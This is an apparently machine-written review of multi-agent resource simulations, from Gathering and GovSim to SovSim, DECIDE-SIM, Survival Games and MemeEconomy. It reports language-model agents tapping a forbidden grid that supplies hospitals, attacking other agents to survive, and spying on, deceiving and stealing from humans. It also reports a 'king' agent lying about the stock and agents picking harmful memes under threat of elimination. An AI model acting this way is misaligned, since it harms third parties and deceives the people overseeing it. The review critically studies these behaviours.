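The same harvest can sustain a fast-growing stock but exhaust a slow-growing one. Five agents that each take 10 units per round from a stock of 100 can continue indefinitely if what remains doubles after each harvest. If it grows by only a quarter, the second round starts with 62.5 units and the third with about 16, which the agents then use up. Slow growth also makes mistakes harder to repair, because after one overharvest there may not be enough rounds left for the stock to recover.

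A stock can last even when it is depleted. If a stock that doubles each round, up to a capacity of 100, has fallen to 40, the group can take 20 per round indefinitely, but it could take 50 per round if it first let the stock recover. Once the stock is full, taking less than 50 doesn't increase the next round's stock, which will be 100 whether the group takes 30 or 50.

The growth factor g also affects the incentive to wait. If the stock is below capacity and an agent leaves one unit it could have taken, that unit becomes g units by the next round. If N agents then harvest everything and divide it equally, the agent gets back g/N units, which are worth γg/N to it now, where γ is its discount factor. With g = 2 and γ = 0.8, the spared unit is worth 1.6 to a sole owner but only 0.32 to one of five agents. With g = 1.25 and the same discount factor, even a sole owner only breaks even.

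### When does a stock count as lost?

Most of these simulations have a collapse point above zero, and a run can pass or fail depending on when the program compares the stock with it. Suppose that a group always takes 60 per cent of a doubling stock that starts at 100. Each round leaves 40 per cent, which doubles to 80 per cent of the previous level. With a collapse point of 5, the last rounds look like this:

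| Round | Before harvest | After harvest | After regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| 11 | 10.7 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 13 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

The stock collapses at the 11th harvest if the program checks it before regrowth, but lasts until the 14th if the check comes afterwards. A 12-round run could therefore count as a failure or a complete success, even though the agents behaved identically. Rounding to whole units can shift the earlier collapse by one round.

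According to its published formulas, GovSim checks for collapse after regrowth. A group's survival time is the last month in which the stock available for harvesting is above 5, so the group in the example would survive all 12 months. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses the stricter rule in a similar simulation called SovSim. Its pool holds up to 120 dollars and also doubles, but it collapses if less than 12 dollars remains after the harvest. That equals a collapse point of 24 dollars after regrowth, or 20 per cent of capacity, compared with 5 per cent in GovSim. Under this rule, a group that takes 60 per cent at each harvest would fail at the eighth.

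GovSim's definition of survival depends only on the stock available in month 12, so a group could catch every fish in that final month and still survive. The definition makes sense for measuring how long a group can keep harvesting, but it would be misleading as a measure of what the group leaves behind.

### Apples that always return

In early work with learning agents, regrowth affected how the agents treated one another rather than whether the resource survived. Leibo and colleagues trained two agents in a game called Gathering. An apple is worth 1 point and reappears a fixed number of frames after an agent eats it. Two hits from an agent's beam remove a rival from the game for a fixed period. Hits earn no points, so the only benefit of attacking is getting apples the rival would have eaten.

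Leibo and colleagues varied both periods and trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting. Agents became more aggressive when apples returned slowly and when a hit removed a rival for longer. A longer removal makes an attack more valuable, and when apples are scarce, removing a rival leaves the attacker apples it couldn't otherwise have had. When apples returned very quickly, agents had no reason to attack because they couldn't gather all the apples even with a rival present.

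A high discount factor made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where an attack takes time now but brings extra apples later. In the two-agent food model, valuing the future gave an agent a reason to keep its partner alive. A high discount factor therefore helps cooperation only if the delayed benefit comes from cooperating.

Larger neural networks also increased aggression in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking up apples. In their second game, where two wolves hunt together, cooperation is the harder skill, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Behaviour can therefore change because of what agents are able to learn, as well as what benefits them.

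Later studies often use Gathering with fixed respawn times, which differ between studies. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), apples return after 40 frames and a removed agent after 20. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses 25 steps for both, on a map with about 120 apple sites. If agents ate every apple as soon as it appeared, that map would supply 4.8 apples per step, more than four agents could gather by moving one cell at a time. Rates of aggression from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the same attack has a different value in each.

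### Patches that can die

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) describes the Commons Game, in which agents can deplete a shared stock of apples. An apple is more likely to grow back if many uneaten apples are nearby. Once the agents empty a local area, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps. The agents also have a beam, and a single hit removes its target for 25 steps.

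An agent alone on a small map learns to harvest sustainably. Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of training for a group on a larger map. In the first, which lasts about 900 episodes, the agents are poor at finding apples, so the stock stays healthy. In the second, they become so efficient that they strip the map about halfway through an episode, and at the low point they collect less than half as many apples as they did when they acted at random.

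After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest begins to recover because the agents have learned to attack one another with a beam. Each hit leaves fewer agents harvesting for a while, which gives the apples time to regrow. Both the total harvest and its sustainability eventually rise slightly above their original levels. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the stock much less sustainably.

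Aggression defines a selfish policy in Gathering, but it preserves the stock in the Commons Game. Its effect depends on the regrowth rule. Attacking removes a harvester, which doesn't help preserve apples that return on a timer but can save a patch that would die if one more agent ate from it. The agents attack for their own gain, however. Late in training, an agent does better by attacking no matter what the others do, even though the group would do best if seven of its members didn't attack.

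Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it maintained a healthy stock and collected more apples than they did. The others generally exhausted the larger remaining area. In another experiment, every agent had a beam and walls divided the map into regions. Inequality was greater where a region was easier to defend, because the first agent to learn to exclude the others could keep most of the apples for a long time.

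The layout therefore matters as well as the average regrowth rate. If 100 apples are split evenly among ten separate patches and agents take five from each, all ten patches can recover. If the agents instead empty five patches, they take the same 50 apples but permanently lose half the growing area. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a world of this kind, HarvestPatch, in which the chance of regrowth depends on the number of apples left in the same patch.

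*OpenSocialJax* (2026) places five language-model agents in a similar orchard for 400 steps. The agents learn from the prompt that apples in another patch don't help an emptied cell regrow. Apples also ripen and eventually rot, so an agent has to consider when to eat as well as how much to leave. An agent hit by the beam returns to its starting area and can't act for 12 steps.

Perolat and colleagues measure sustainability by the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that stops halfway through scores about 250. This measure should be read together with the total harvest, because a group that gathered a single apple near the end would score almost 1,000.

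### What the agents can observe

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) changed what the agents knew rather than the stock. They trained groups of up to 64 learning agents on a model of a commercial fishery. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing and observes only its own past actions and rewards.

The stock that remains after harvesting, x, grows to

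F(x) = x·e^(r(1 − x/S)),

where r is the growth rate and S is the level at which an unfished stock settles. The catch is the current stock times E/(2S), where E is the group's total effort, up to the whole stock. (This holds while the stock is no greater than 2S.) Fish become harder to catch as the stock falls, so the same effort always takes the same fraction.

When few fish are left, the stock multiplies by almost e^r per round, so it can recover only if the group takes a smaller fraction than 1 − 1/e^r each round. This threshold is the earlier formula with g = e^r. Danassis and colleagues limit r to between about 0.232 and 2.678 to avoid unstable growth. At the lower limit, a small stock can withstand a harvest of about 21 per cent per round, and at the upper limit about 93 per cent. If the agents' combined maximum effort takes less than the threshold for their r, they can't fish the stock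 to extinction however greedy they are.

The signal was an arbitrary, repeating sequence of numbers that every agent could see. It contained no information about the fish, but agents could use it to coordinate. For example, one agent can learn to fish when the number is 1 and another when it is 2, or all of them can learn to rest when it is 3. Danassis and colleagues also prove that a sole owner who values future income as much as present income should always fish either at full effort or not at all. An efficient policy can therefore include pauses, but agents that see only their own history have no obvious way to pause together.

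The signal widened the range of environmental parameters in which the agents harvested sustainably by 46 per cent on average and by up to 300 per cent. It also raised the agents' total income by 258 per cent on average. These are relative figures, so the largest increases may come from cases where the agents did very badly without the signal. For example, a range that grows from one setting to four has widened by 300 per cent. Still, the result shows that whether a stock lasts or collapses depends on more than the stock itself.

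Other information can lead a group to either preserve or deplete a common stock. In the agent-based model of *Majority illusion drives the spontaneous emergence* (2025), users of a resource see only their neighbours in a social network. If a few heavy users are visible to many others, most users may believe that heavy use is the norm when it isn't. This mistake can tip the whole population into a state where the resource is either abundant or depleted.

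### GovSim

Language-model agents can read the rules of regrowth in their prompt instead of learning them by trial and error. In GovSim, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they decide privately and simultaneously how much to catch. The program then reveals the catches, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent gets these rules in its prompt, along with an instruction to maximise its income over many months.

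Piatti and colleagues used the same constants in two other scenarios, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. They ran each of the three scenarios five times per model, for a total of 15 runs. In the main results, the stock lasted 12 months in eight runs with GPT-4o (a survival rate of 53.3 per cent), seven with Claude 3 Opus, six with GPT-4-turbo, three with Qwen-110B and one with GPT-4. The other eight models had no successful runs, and most of them used up the stock in the first month.

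An agent could earn 120 units over the year if the group always took the sustainable harvest and divided it equally. GPT-4o agents earned 66 on average. Agents using several of the weakest models earned only 20, the amount each agent gets when the group takes everything in the first month, so overharvesting left them individually worse off than sustainable harvesting would have.

The models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, although the resource regrew by the same rule in all three. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier to reason about because it involves only one quantity, whereas the pasture has both grass and sheep. The way a scenario is described to agents can change how long the stock lasts, even if all the constants stay the same.

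Other changes affected the agents or their communication:

- **No discussion.** Among the four models with survival rates above 10 per cent, agents that couldn't talk overused the stock by 22 per cent more.
- **A greedy newcomer.** With GPT-4o, four agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined with the goal of maximising its own profit. The survival rate was 33.3 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent in the standard version.
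- **A reminder of the collective effect.** Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. The average survival time increased by four months.

Piatti and colleagues call the last change universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The sentence also gives agents the result of the sustainable-harvest calculation, so it may have helped by prompting moral reasoning, by doing the arithmetic for them, or both. The arithmetic mattered in a separate test, where models had to choose a sustainable catch on their own. No model succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time, and models with better scores also kept the stock alive longer in the simulation.

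GovSim's models date from 2024 or earlier, so its survival rates don't show what newer models would do. The experiment also used only one stock, which doubled. At a growth factor of 1.25, the sustainable catch would fall from 10 tons per agent to 4, and the discussions might be harder because there would be less to divide.

### A lake close to the boundary

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) varied the growth rate in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Ten agents fish in a lake with a capacity of 300 units, and each must consume a fixed amount per round. Agents with negative wealth die. Unlike in GovSim, the prompt gives no formula for how the fish regrow or how effort turns into a catch. Agents observe the results of their own and others' fishing, can punish one another, and vote on a common policy.

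After the harvest, the remaining stock R grows by

rR(1 − R/K),

where K is the lake's capacity. Growth is greatest when R is half of K, and its maximum is rK/4. Gupta and colleagues compare a harsh lake with r = 0.2 and a rich one with r = 0.6. The highest catch that either can sustain follows from the formula:

| Lake | Total per round | Per agent | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, r = 0.2 | 15 | 1.5 | 5% |
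| Rich, r = 0.6 | 45 | 4.5 | 15% |
| GovSim, for comparison | 50 | 10 | 50% |

If each agent needed more than 1.5 units per round, the harsh lake couldn't support all ten indefinitely. The paper doesn't state how much the agents consume, so it is unclear whether lasting survival was possible there.

Gupta and colleagues chose these growth rates after sweeping r from 0.2 to 0.8 with simple rule-based agents. They were looking for settings near a boundary between cooperation and collapse, where governance could make a difference. This is a sensible way to compare norms, since no norm can change the outcome in a lake that always lasts or always fails. But the effects are probably larger than they would be in a randomly chosen lake.

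Among the rule-based agents, altruistic groups lasted longer than selfish ones in the harsh lake. In the rich lake, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, some of which starved because they caught too little. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first agent dies, so a short survival time can mean too much fishing or too little.

"Altruistic" is also a relative term in this experiment. Even the strictest altruistic agents accept a catch of 4 units per agent. If all ten took that much, the group would catch 40 units per round, well over twice what the harsh lake can replace. The account of punishment is inconsistent. Selfish agents punish less according to the text, but they have the higher probability of punishing in the parameter table.

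The language-model agents started with short written beliefs, such as preserving the lake for future generations or taking as much as possible before others do. Each condition had ten runs of up to 50 rounds. In the harsh lake, larger models lasted longer with altruistic beliefs, while smaller ones collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. In the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than every other model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds.

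The models' proposed policies may help explain this difference. In published examples from the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 agents cut their fishing effort to 0.6 of the maximum by round 10 and later allowed slightly more. GPT-4o agents cut theirs more slowly, reaching 0.6 around round 30 and staying there. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a greater willingness to explore in DeepSeek-R1. The right effort depends on the stock's growth rate, so a group with a good norm for one lake may need a new one if that rate changes.

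Gupta and colleagues also tested groups whose agents could neither learn from others' results nor vote on a policy. These groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all conditions. Voting alone worked particularly well for groups with selfish beliefs, which lasted 38.2 rounds. Learning from successful neighbours can harm such groups, because the agent with the largest catch looks successful until the fish run out.

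### When one agent can take more

SovSim keeps the stock's constants fixed and varies the agents' power over the stock. Four agents share it for 12 rounds without discussion. In the equal version, they act simultaneously and can each take up to 30 dollars in steps of 3. In the boss version, one agent moves last and sees what the others took, but has the same 30-dollar limit. In the king version, one agent also moves last but can take everything that is left. In the fourth version, the king first tells the others the size of the stock and can lie about it.

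Borah tested eleven models with five runs per version. The main results cover six of them:

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, survival was on average 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. The larger drop with a king shows that the limit on individual harvests matters. If three agents take their sustainable share of 15 dollars each and a boss takes the maximum of 30, the pool still starts the next round with 90. A king can take all 75 dollars the others leave and end the game.

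Emptying the pool early is a mistake even for a selfish king. Each round, an agent receives a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves in the pool. A king who takes all 75 dollars at once gets 25. If it takes 15 per round like the others, it gets 5 from its harvest and 15 from the pool each round, or 240 over 12 rounds. It gains by emptying the pool only in the final round. In the published examples of successful runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king takes little at first and a large share at the end.

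When asked directly, the models could often identify the sustainable choice. All six chose the sustainable strategy at least 92 per cent of the time in a test on maximising income over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini also scored 100 per cent at choosing a sustainable amount, yet its pool collapsed in the first round of every run with an ordinary king. In GovSim, better scores on such tests correlated with longer survival, but in SovSim a single powerful agent can cancel out the restraint of the other three.

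GPT-4o sustained the pool in every SovSim run with equal agents, but in only 53.3 per cent of GovSim runs. Both stocks double and both simulations last 12 rounds, so neither growth rate nor run length can explain the difference. The harvest limit may explain it, since any GovSim agent can ask for the whole lake. The timing of rewards may also matter, because unharvested dollars in SovSim pay everyone immediately, whereas fish left in the lake benefit agents only later. The number of agents and the prompts differ too, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

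SovSim's efficiency score counts the total harvest, but agents are also paid for unharvested dollars, so a group can earn more with a lower score. Equal GPT-5 agents had a perfect score of 1.00 and earned 925 dollars as a group. GPT-4o agents scored 0.81 but earned 1,052 dollars because they harvested less. The group would earn the most, 1,440 dollars, if no agent ever harvested anything.

SovSim's published survival times seem to include the round in which the pool collapses, although its formula counts a round only if at least 12 dollars remain after the harvest. GPT-4o-mini groups with an ordinary king took about 117 of the 120 dollars in the first round, so their survival time should be 0, but the table lists 1.

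This matters in the final round, because the agents know how many rounds remain. Equal Llama agents earned exactly 920 dollars per run, which is what a group gets if it takes 60 dollars in each of the first eleven rounds and all 120 in the last (11 × 80 + 40). If they did this, their 100 per cent survival rate includes pools they emptied at the end, and by the printed formula those pools would have survived only 11 rounds. The main effect of a king would remain, since most pools with a king collapsed within the first four rounds.

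### Which constants did the studies vary?

| Study | Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Apple return time, removal time, discount factor, amount of stored experience, network size | Episode length, reward per apple |
| Perolat and colleagues | Map layout, which agents can use the beam | Regrowth rule, 25-step removal |
| Danassis and colleagues | Shared signal, environmental parameters, group size | Learning algorithm, reward structure |
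| Piatti and colleagues | Model, scenario, discussion, newcomer, reminder | 5 agents, capacity 100, doubling, collapse point 5, 12 months |
| Gupta and colleagues | Growth rate, penalty, starting beliefs, model, social learning and voting | 10 agents, capacity 300 |
| Borah | Model, order of moves, harvest limit, king's ability to lie | 4 agents, capacity 120, doubling, collapse point 12, 12 rounds |

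Of these three language-model studies, only Gupta and colleagues' varied regrowth, and it tested its language-model agents at just two growth rates. None varied the collapse point or capacity. Their survival rates can therefore rank models within one setting, but the ranking may change in another. In the rich lake, for example, DeepSeek-R1 clearly outlasted the other models, but in the harsh lake the only significant difference was between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A sweep of growth rates, like those described later, could show whether GovSim's models failed because they were greedy or because they used a fixed catch that the stock couldn't replace.

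## Does scarcity make language-model agents break ethical rules?

In DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one language model can draw power from a legitimate shared battery or from a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. This differs from a shared fishery, where agents can take too many fish but no rule forbids fishing itself. Mohammadi and Yavari varied the amount of legitimate power to test whether a shortage makes agents use the grid. Several models used the grid more when legitimate power was scarce, but most of these also used it heavily when they had far more power than they needed.

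### Could everyone survive without the grid?

An agent takes one action per turn. In the battery room, it can draw between 0.5 and 5 units. At the grid's access point, it can tap 10 units at a time, and the grid never runs out. Agents can transfer power only if both are at a discussion table. Moving between locations takes a turn, so the agent uses a unit for upkeep.

The prompt calls tapping the grid "a major ethical violation", but the program imposes no penalty for it. The prompt also states that the agent's primary goal is to survive. Mohammadi and Yavari call this prompt neutral, yet an agent that taps the grid when short of power is following the instruction to survive while breaking the ethical one.

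The three resource levels differ in two constants, the agents' starting power and the size of the battery:

| Level | Starting power per agent | Shared battery | Total supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Medium | 15 | 15 | 75 |
| High | 30 | 30 | 150 |

Mohammadi and Yavari calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to last 13 turns, or 50 units for all four. At the medium and high levels, every agent starts with enough and doesn't need the battery. At the low level, each agent starts 2.5 units short, and the battery holds exactly the 10 units the group lacks. By this count, everyone can survive without the grid at all three levels, but the low level leaves no margin. If two agents draw 3 units each from the battery, the other two can draw only 2 each and fall short.

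The figure of 12.5 covers twelve upkeep deductions and a remainder of 0.5. If the program deducts upkeep in all 13 turns, each agent needs more than 13 units and the group more than 52, so the low level falls slightly short. A published log supports this stricter count. An agent that started with 30 units reports having 29 in its first turn, which suggests that the program deducts upkeep before the agent acts. If so, at most three of the four agents could survive at the low level without the grid. The other two levels are feasible on either count.

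### Violations at each level

Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models, running each ten times at each level. The table shows the average number of times the four agents together tapped the grid in a run, and the share of agents that survived at the low level. At the other two levels, nearly all agents survived.

| Model | High | Medium | Low | Survival at low level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
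| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100% |
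| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100% |

The behaviour of five of the 11 models changed significantly with the resource level: the last four in the table and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. Qwen-2.5-72B had the largest increase, from 19.7 violations per run to 31.3. The change in Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B is much less impressive because its agents committed only nine violations in ten runs at the low resource level, and the published standard deviation implies that seven of them came from a single run.

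Mohammadi and Yavari sort the models into ethical, exploitative and context-dependent types, but the types overlap. They list Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini as both exploitative and context-dependent. They classify Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B as ethical, although it is one of the five models that responded to scarcity. The table shows a clearer difference between models that rarely tapped the grid at any level and models that tapped it constantly at every level.

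Agents hardly ever gave one another power. Seven of the 11 models made no transfers in any run, and the highest average was 1.6 per run, for GPT-4o-mini at the low level. At the medium and high levels, this is weak evidence about the agents' generosity, because no agent needed a transfer to survive. At the low level, a transfer could have saved an agent that had drawn too little. But the prompt may have discouraged agents from arranging one, because it includes a warning that every turn spent talking "costs you precious power", even though waiting or moving uses just as much.

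### Did the agents need the power?

At the low level, a single tap keeps an agent alive by giving it 20 units for 13 turns. Four taps would save the whole group even if nobody used the battery. Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 31.3 violations per run, so at least 27 of them brought in power that no agent needed. At the medium and high levels, none of the violations was necessary.

Most of the increase in violations also came between the high and medium levels, at both of which every agent starts with enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash's violations rose from 24.7 at the high level to 34.3 at the medium level, then only to 36.0 at the low level. About two-thirds of Qwen-2.5-72B's increase came between the high and medium levels. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's violations peaked at the medium level.

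A simpler explanation is that the smaller battery runs out sooner. In the published examples for Qwen-2.5-72B, the agents use the battery until it is empty and then all switch to the grid. They start tapping the grid in turn 7 at the high level, which leaves six turns, and in turn 5 at the low level, which leaves nine. Four agents can therefore make up to 24 taps at the high level and 36 at the low level. That difference of 12 is close to the actual difference of 11.6 between the averages, so the smaller battery could produce nearly the whole increase even if the agents follow the same policy at both levels.

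The logs also show agents misjudging how much they need. In turn 5 of one run, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent describes 16 units as "dangerously low", although that is almost twice what it needs for the rest of the game. At the high level, another with 29 units sets out for the grid in the first turn to gain an early advantage.

The resource level also changes the prompt's wording. When an agent's power falls below 5 units, the program adds a warning that the agent is in "a personal crisis". An agent that never acquires any power sees this warning after six upkeep deductions at the low level, after eleven at the medium level and never at the high level. Any increase in violations late in a run could be a response to the warning rather than to the amount of power left. But the warning can't explain the earliest violations, because agents in the published low-level runs still have 7 or 10 units when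 they decide to go to the grid in turn 3.

DECIDE-SIM shows that some models break an explicit rule more often in the low-resource setting, but it does not show that need is the cause. Isolating the effect of need would require varying the starting power while keeping the battery the same size and leaving out the warning.

### Guilt and satisfaction as feedback

Mohammadi and Yavari tried to reduce violations in Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-2.5-72B with an "Ethical Self-Regulation System". It keeps two numbers for each agent, "cortisol" for guilt and "endorphin" for satisfaction. Tapping the grid adds 10 to an agent's cortisol. A transfer adds 8 to the endorphin of both giver and recipient, and a turn at the discussion table adds 5. Both numbers fall by 1 per turn and can't exceed 10.

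When either of the two numbers passes a threshold, the program adds a sentence to the agent's prompt. The sentence for high cortisol expresses strong guilt and an impulse to "rectify my mistake". The numbers affect the agent only through this added text, which depends on what the agent has just done. An extended version also gives the agent a written memory of each violation and the guilt that followed.

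For comparison, Mohammadi and Yavari put similar statements about guilt and satisfaction in the prompt from the start, without any feedback. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

| Model and level | No intervention | Prompt alone | Feedback | Feedback and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high | 24.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium | 34.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
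| Gemini 2.0 Flash, low | 36.0 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, high | 19.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, medium | 27.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, low | 31.3 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

All three interventions greatly reduced violations. Mohammadi and Yavari's claim that the prompt alone was far less effective than the feedback holds only for Qwen-2.5-72B at the low level. In the other five comparisons, the two differ by at most 2.1 violations, and at the high level the prompt alone did better for both models. The evidence for the memory is stronger, since feedback with memory led to fewer violations than the prompt alone in five of the six comparisons.

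The guilt feedback accounted for most of the reduction in violations. At the low level, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents committed 33.1 violations per run with only the satisfaction feedback, compared with 8.8 with only the guilt feedback. But an agent receives a guilt message only after it taps the grid, so the feedback can't prevent its first violation. Qwen-2.5-72B with memory averaged 3.9 violations at the low level, which is close to one tap per agent.

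The paper's headline figure of over 1,000 per cent overstates the effect on cooperation. The prosocial scores behind that figure add the number of messages and invitations to the rate of transfers per turn. For Gemini 2.0 Flash at the low level, messages and invitations account for 10.90 of the 10.94 score with feedback, while transfers rose from none to 2.3 per run. Agents with the prompt alone made more transfers than agents with feedback in all six comparisons. For Qwen-2.5-72B at the high level, agents made 19.4 transfers with the prompt alone and 1.0 with feedback.

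Mohammadi and Yavari object that the prompt alone encourages "transactional morality". In the logs, some agents plan a violation together with the gift that will make up for it. The feedback makes this harder because it arrives only after the violation. In either case, the agents make amends to one another, by apologising and sharing power, rather than to the hospitals and homes they harmed, because DECIDE-SIM has no action that returns power to them.

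### Attacking another agent for its energy

No rule forbids violence in Masumori and Ikegami's Sugarscape-style world, so an attack harms another agent without violating an instruction. In their test of extreme scarcity, two agents stand next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still uses 1 unit per step and moving uses 2. An agent that doesn't move can last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it kills the other at the start and takes its energy.

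GPT-4o agents attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents shared energy in 83 per cent of trials, which could extend the other agent's life only by shortening their own. The abstract attributes attack rates above 80 per cent to the "strongest models", but only GPT-4o exceeded that rate, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

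Masumori and Ikegami then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, and GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. They suggest that the original attacks may therefore reflect a survival instinct rather than game-playing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, however, stayed at 50 per cent. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are unclear because the table shows a drop from 50 per cent to zero, but according to the text, the model avoided attacks only without the added sentence.

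All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect.

The two-agent test also has no version with plenty of food, so it can't show how much scarcity contributed to the attacks. In a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked occasionally. GPT-4o agents often shared energy there, but never did so in the two-agent test with the original prompt.

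### A robot with too little food

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2025) examines how a robot treats humans when food is limited. The model being tested controls the robot, and GPT-4o plays its owner and another human. In the main experiment, each agent starts with 15 units of food and no more is added. An agent must eat 3 units a day to stay healthy, so its supply lasts five days. An automated evaluator based on a language model searches the records for violations such as theft, deception and spying.

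Over three runs per model, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.33 violations a run, DeepSeek-V3 0.67 and o4-mini 0.33. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo had none. Of DeepSeek-R1's 13 violations, 11 were spying and two were deception. No robot stole food or attacked anyone.

Most of the robots' deaths had little to do with a shortage of food. GPT-4o's robot died after two days on average, with 12 of its 15 units of food uneaten. Agents must state explicitly that they are eating and can eat only one unit per meal, and the robots seem to have starved because they handled these rules badly. Neither the main experiment nor the two-agent attack test has a condition with abundant food.

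A second experiment makes the need for food much more serious. The robot starts with none, its owner with 10 units and the other human with 100. Chen and colleagues ran it ten times per model and recorded only the robot's plan for the first day. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations (17 of them thefts), an average of 3.6 per day, compared with 1.44 in the main experiment. o4-mini planned two thefts, and DeepSeek-V3 planned no violations.

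DeepSeek-R1's increase is consistent with need leading to violations, but inequality increased along with need. A robot may plan to steal because it is starving, because someone else has 100 units, or for both reasons. The prompt could also have suggested theft. Published examples of it include the statement that avoiding death is "always your top priority" and mention robbing or stealing as ways to get food.

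Changes to the instructions had larger effects than any difference in food. Adding a prompt about ethics eliminated all violations in the second experiment. In a separate test, a manipulative prompt designed to override the models' safety training raised the number of violations from zero to between 181 and 244, depending on the model. However, *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested models on 1,000 cases in which they had to choose between accepting their own destruction and harming society, and found that a simple defensive prompt had only a limited effect.

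### Tests with newer models

The models in DECIDE-SIM, the Sugarscape-style study and *Survival Games* date from 2025 or earlier. Two 2026 studies test newer models, but neither includes the most capable ones released in the second half of that year.

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as investors in internet memes. In each round, an agent chose a meme to post and earned "karma" based on the meme's popularity. Some memes were harmful, for example because they contained slurs or false claims about a public figure. The researchers warned agents in the prompt that such memes might be removed. In the high-pressure condition, they also set a target of 50,000 karma and threatened to eliminate agents that missed it.

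All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 went from 39 to 61 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 30 to 44 per cent. As in DECIDE-SIM, violations also occurred without the threat, with the models choosing harmful memes 26 to 79 per cent of the time. The figures for individual models may be based on few choices. GPT-5.1's percentages exactly match 9 and 14 harmful choices out of 23, although the paper states that all its experiments use 98 events.

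The full high-pressure prompt also describes a history of losses and blames the agent for them. To find out which part mattered, Sakib and colleagues added the elements one at a time for three models:

| Elements in the prompt | Average change in harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Higher target | +9.3 points |
| Higher target and elimination | +29.3 points |
| The same, with a history of losses | +14.4 points |
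| The same, with blame | +17.6 points |

The threat of elimination had the largest effect, much as the bankruptcy rule in MoralSim made some models less cooperative. But choosing harmful memes was a poor way to avoid elimination, because they earned less on average than the alternatives after accounting for removals. When Sakib and colleagues asked three models to advise a client instead of investing for themselves, harmful choices increased by a further 9.1 points on average. The threat to an agent's own survival therefore can't be the whole explanation.

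The stated risk of removal affected the models' choices mainly under high pressure. When Sakib and colleagues lowered it from 30 to 20 per cent for four models, harmful choices changed by no more than 3 points in the ordinary condition but rose by 8 to 17 points in the high-pressure condition. A researcher who varied the risk only in the ordinary condition would conclude that it hardly affects behaviour.

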